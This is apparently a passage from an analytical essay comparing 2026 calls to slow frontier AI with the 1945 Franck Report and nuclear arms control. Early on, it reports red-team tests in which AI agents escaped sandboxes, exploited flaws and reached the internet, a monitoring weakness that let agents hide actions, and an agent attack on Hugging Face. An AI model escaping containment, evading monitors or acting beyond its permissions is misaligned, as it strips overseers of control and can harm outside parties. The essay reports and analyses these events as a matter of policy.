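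OpenAI spent part of the pause asking teams of AI agents to break out of their closed test environments. Some found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

Outside evaluators were more cautious. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, reported on 22 October that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Inspectors with access to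 a company can evidently find faults that it has missed, but in this case OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume training.

The model's escape was the immediate cause of the pause, so the timing, eight days after Amodei's first essay, is poor evidence that his appeal worked. The closest parallel in 1945 is Truman's order to stop the atomic bombing, which followed the destruction of two cities rather than an appeal from scientists.

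Anthropic's delay is better evidence that an appeal can lead to action. The company postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

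Anthropic could wait six weeks without losing its lead over the Chinese models that CAISI and AISI tested, which were four to eight months behind. It took a greater risk with OpenAI. Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, points out that this period lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

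### Commercial motives

Franck and Szilard had no company to promote. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. The morning after the essay, its share price rose about 8 percent. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the announcement did not obviously cost the company anything.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which could mean that the leading company keeps its lead.

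Amodei may gain from his proposal and still be right about the danger. A better test of his sincerity is what Anthropic does when caution puts it at a disadvantage, and its record is mixed. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), a group reported in early November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. The six-week delay became public later that month, and it is too early to tell whether it has changed that rate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to raise its safety standards also encourages other companies to race.

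Companies have nevertheless endorsed these appeals to a degree that Groves never considered. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main concern, because a company can cause harm with a system it has never released. The July attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing.

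Meta employees were among the signers in July. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than themselves, and that researchers would have to leave their "default path". Like *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, the essay was a warning from inside the industry, but it did not commit Meta to a delay.

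### Washington and Beijing

The US government had restricted AI models even before the employees' letter. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged that it had similar abilities. The government can therefore hold back a finished model. The signers and Amodei were asking for control over the speed of research inside the companies, which is harder to achieve.

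President Trump rejected a general slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and compares the dispute to one between Oppenheimer and Truman. Later that autumn the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, encouraged outside evaluation similar to what Amodei had proposed. Trump still opposed rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, but also said that "we have to watch it".

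Some members of Congress think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants an urgent pause. Amodei opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Devor had read the September essay as supporting a pause if the government enforced it, so Amodei's position has either changed or become clearer.

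Talks with China have moved faster than talks with the Soviet Union did in 1945. In late September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China welcomed it as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). Before Trump's trip to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

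After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was oral and that neither side included it in a written statement. This is more than Truman offered Stalin at Potsdam, but the aims Bessent listed did not include slowing development. The think tank IFP has suggested using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying that both sides follow them. Without verification, Amodei's third step would have the same weakness that Franck's committee saw in a nuclear treaty without inspection.

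### Openings for radical proposals

Several scholars have looked to the early years of nuclear control for guidance on AI. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the period from 1944 to 1951 in a 2021 report, which Hatz summarises in her review. They found that the shock of the bomb briefly made politicians take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Great powers discussed how to avoid an arms race, and influential Americans were willing to consider giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. The opportunity passed as the Cold War developed, and Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, domestic politics and governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty.

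The summer of 2026 had some features of such an opening, as the heads of competing companies supported outside inspection and legislators proposed bans. But the attack at Hugging Face hurt nobody, and Amodei thought this made it easy to dismiss. Governments discussed international control of the bomb most seriously after it had destroyed two cities. If it takes a disaster of that kind to create an opening, AI researchers may get a better hearing only after the harm they want to prevent has happened.

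Another lesson concerns fairness. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Beijing's response to Amodei resembles the Soviet one. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and hold back China's AI. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. American officials may consider these controls essential, but the controls make his offer look unfair to Beijing, as the Baruch Plan did to Moscow.

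Sharing safety methods could be difficult even if both governments want to. Jeffrey Ding compared American attempts to cooperate with Russia and with China on nuclear safety, and found that complex technologies required more trust. Explaining how a safeguard works can reveal secrets about the system it protects. The same problem could arise when the two governments share their methods of testing advanced models.

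### How far the comparison holds

The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina rejected the general comparison around 2019 in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They were replying to people who wanted a crash programme to build AI. Some of their objections have held up better than others.

| Objection | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physicists understood fission before the project began, but nobody understands the principles of intelligence | Still largely true, although developers have made rapid progress without that understanding |
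| The bomb was a clearly defined problem, and everyone at Trinity could see that it had worked | Still true, since researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence |
| The war brought the leading experts together under military control | Still true, since the experts work for competing companies |
| No AI project had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Out of date, since four companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026 |
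| Fear of Hitler gave the work unusual urgency | Partly out of date, since many people now fear a rival or AI itself |

Martin and Halina suggested the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, it gradually became part of everything else, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. The comparison suits the ordinary use of AI well, but it is less helpful for judging a warning from engineers that their next machine might escape their control, because builders of power stations had no reason to give such a warning.

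They did accept one similarity, the one that matters most for the appeals. Scientists can create a technology and still have little influence over how governments use it. The events of 2026 support this for governments but less well for companies, because Amodei could delay his own model, whereas Franck could only write to Stimson.

Hatz answers critics of the nuclear analogy differently. She reviewed 43 works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found that many of the uses did not depend on a close resemblance between the technologies. Scholars drew on the history for terms to describe rivalry, examples of failed policies, and evidence that governments had once considered very ambitious plans. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI because the technologies differ is also useful.

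This is a good defence of studying the history, but it does not make the history a reliable guide to what will happen. Hatz selected works that look for lessons in the nuclear case, so her review shows more about how scholars use the comparison than about how often it leads them to the right answer. The failure of the Franck Report is a reason to examine how an appeal reaches the people who decide, but it is weak evidence that the AI appeals will fail too. Ord recommends reading the history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

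The largest practical difference is that AI has so many uses. Franck's committee could ask the government not to use the bomb on Japan without denying Japanese cities any benefit. Delaying AI could also delay medical treatments, which Amodei gives as a reason not to stop. Windows on Theory adds that progress can make some systems safer, such as self-driving cars. It also questions whether pauses make any long-term difference, because the technology becomes cheaper to build and several countries may then reach it at about the same time. Amodei's case depends on researchers learning enough about controlling AI in an extra year or two, rather than on a permanent difference. Neither he nor his critics can yet show whether researchers would learn enough in that time.

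Controls on AI would also have to work differently from controls on nuclear weapons. Franck's committee suggested rationing uranium, and some scholars now propose controlling advanced chips in a similar way, but rationing chips would not stop anyone from copying a finished model.

Finally, an AI system may cause harm through its own actions. A bomb stays in storage until somebody decides to drop it, so the scientists of 1945 could appeal to the person responsible for that decision. But nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess a model before they train it or use it internally, because the harm may already have happened by the time they consider releasing it.
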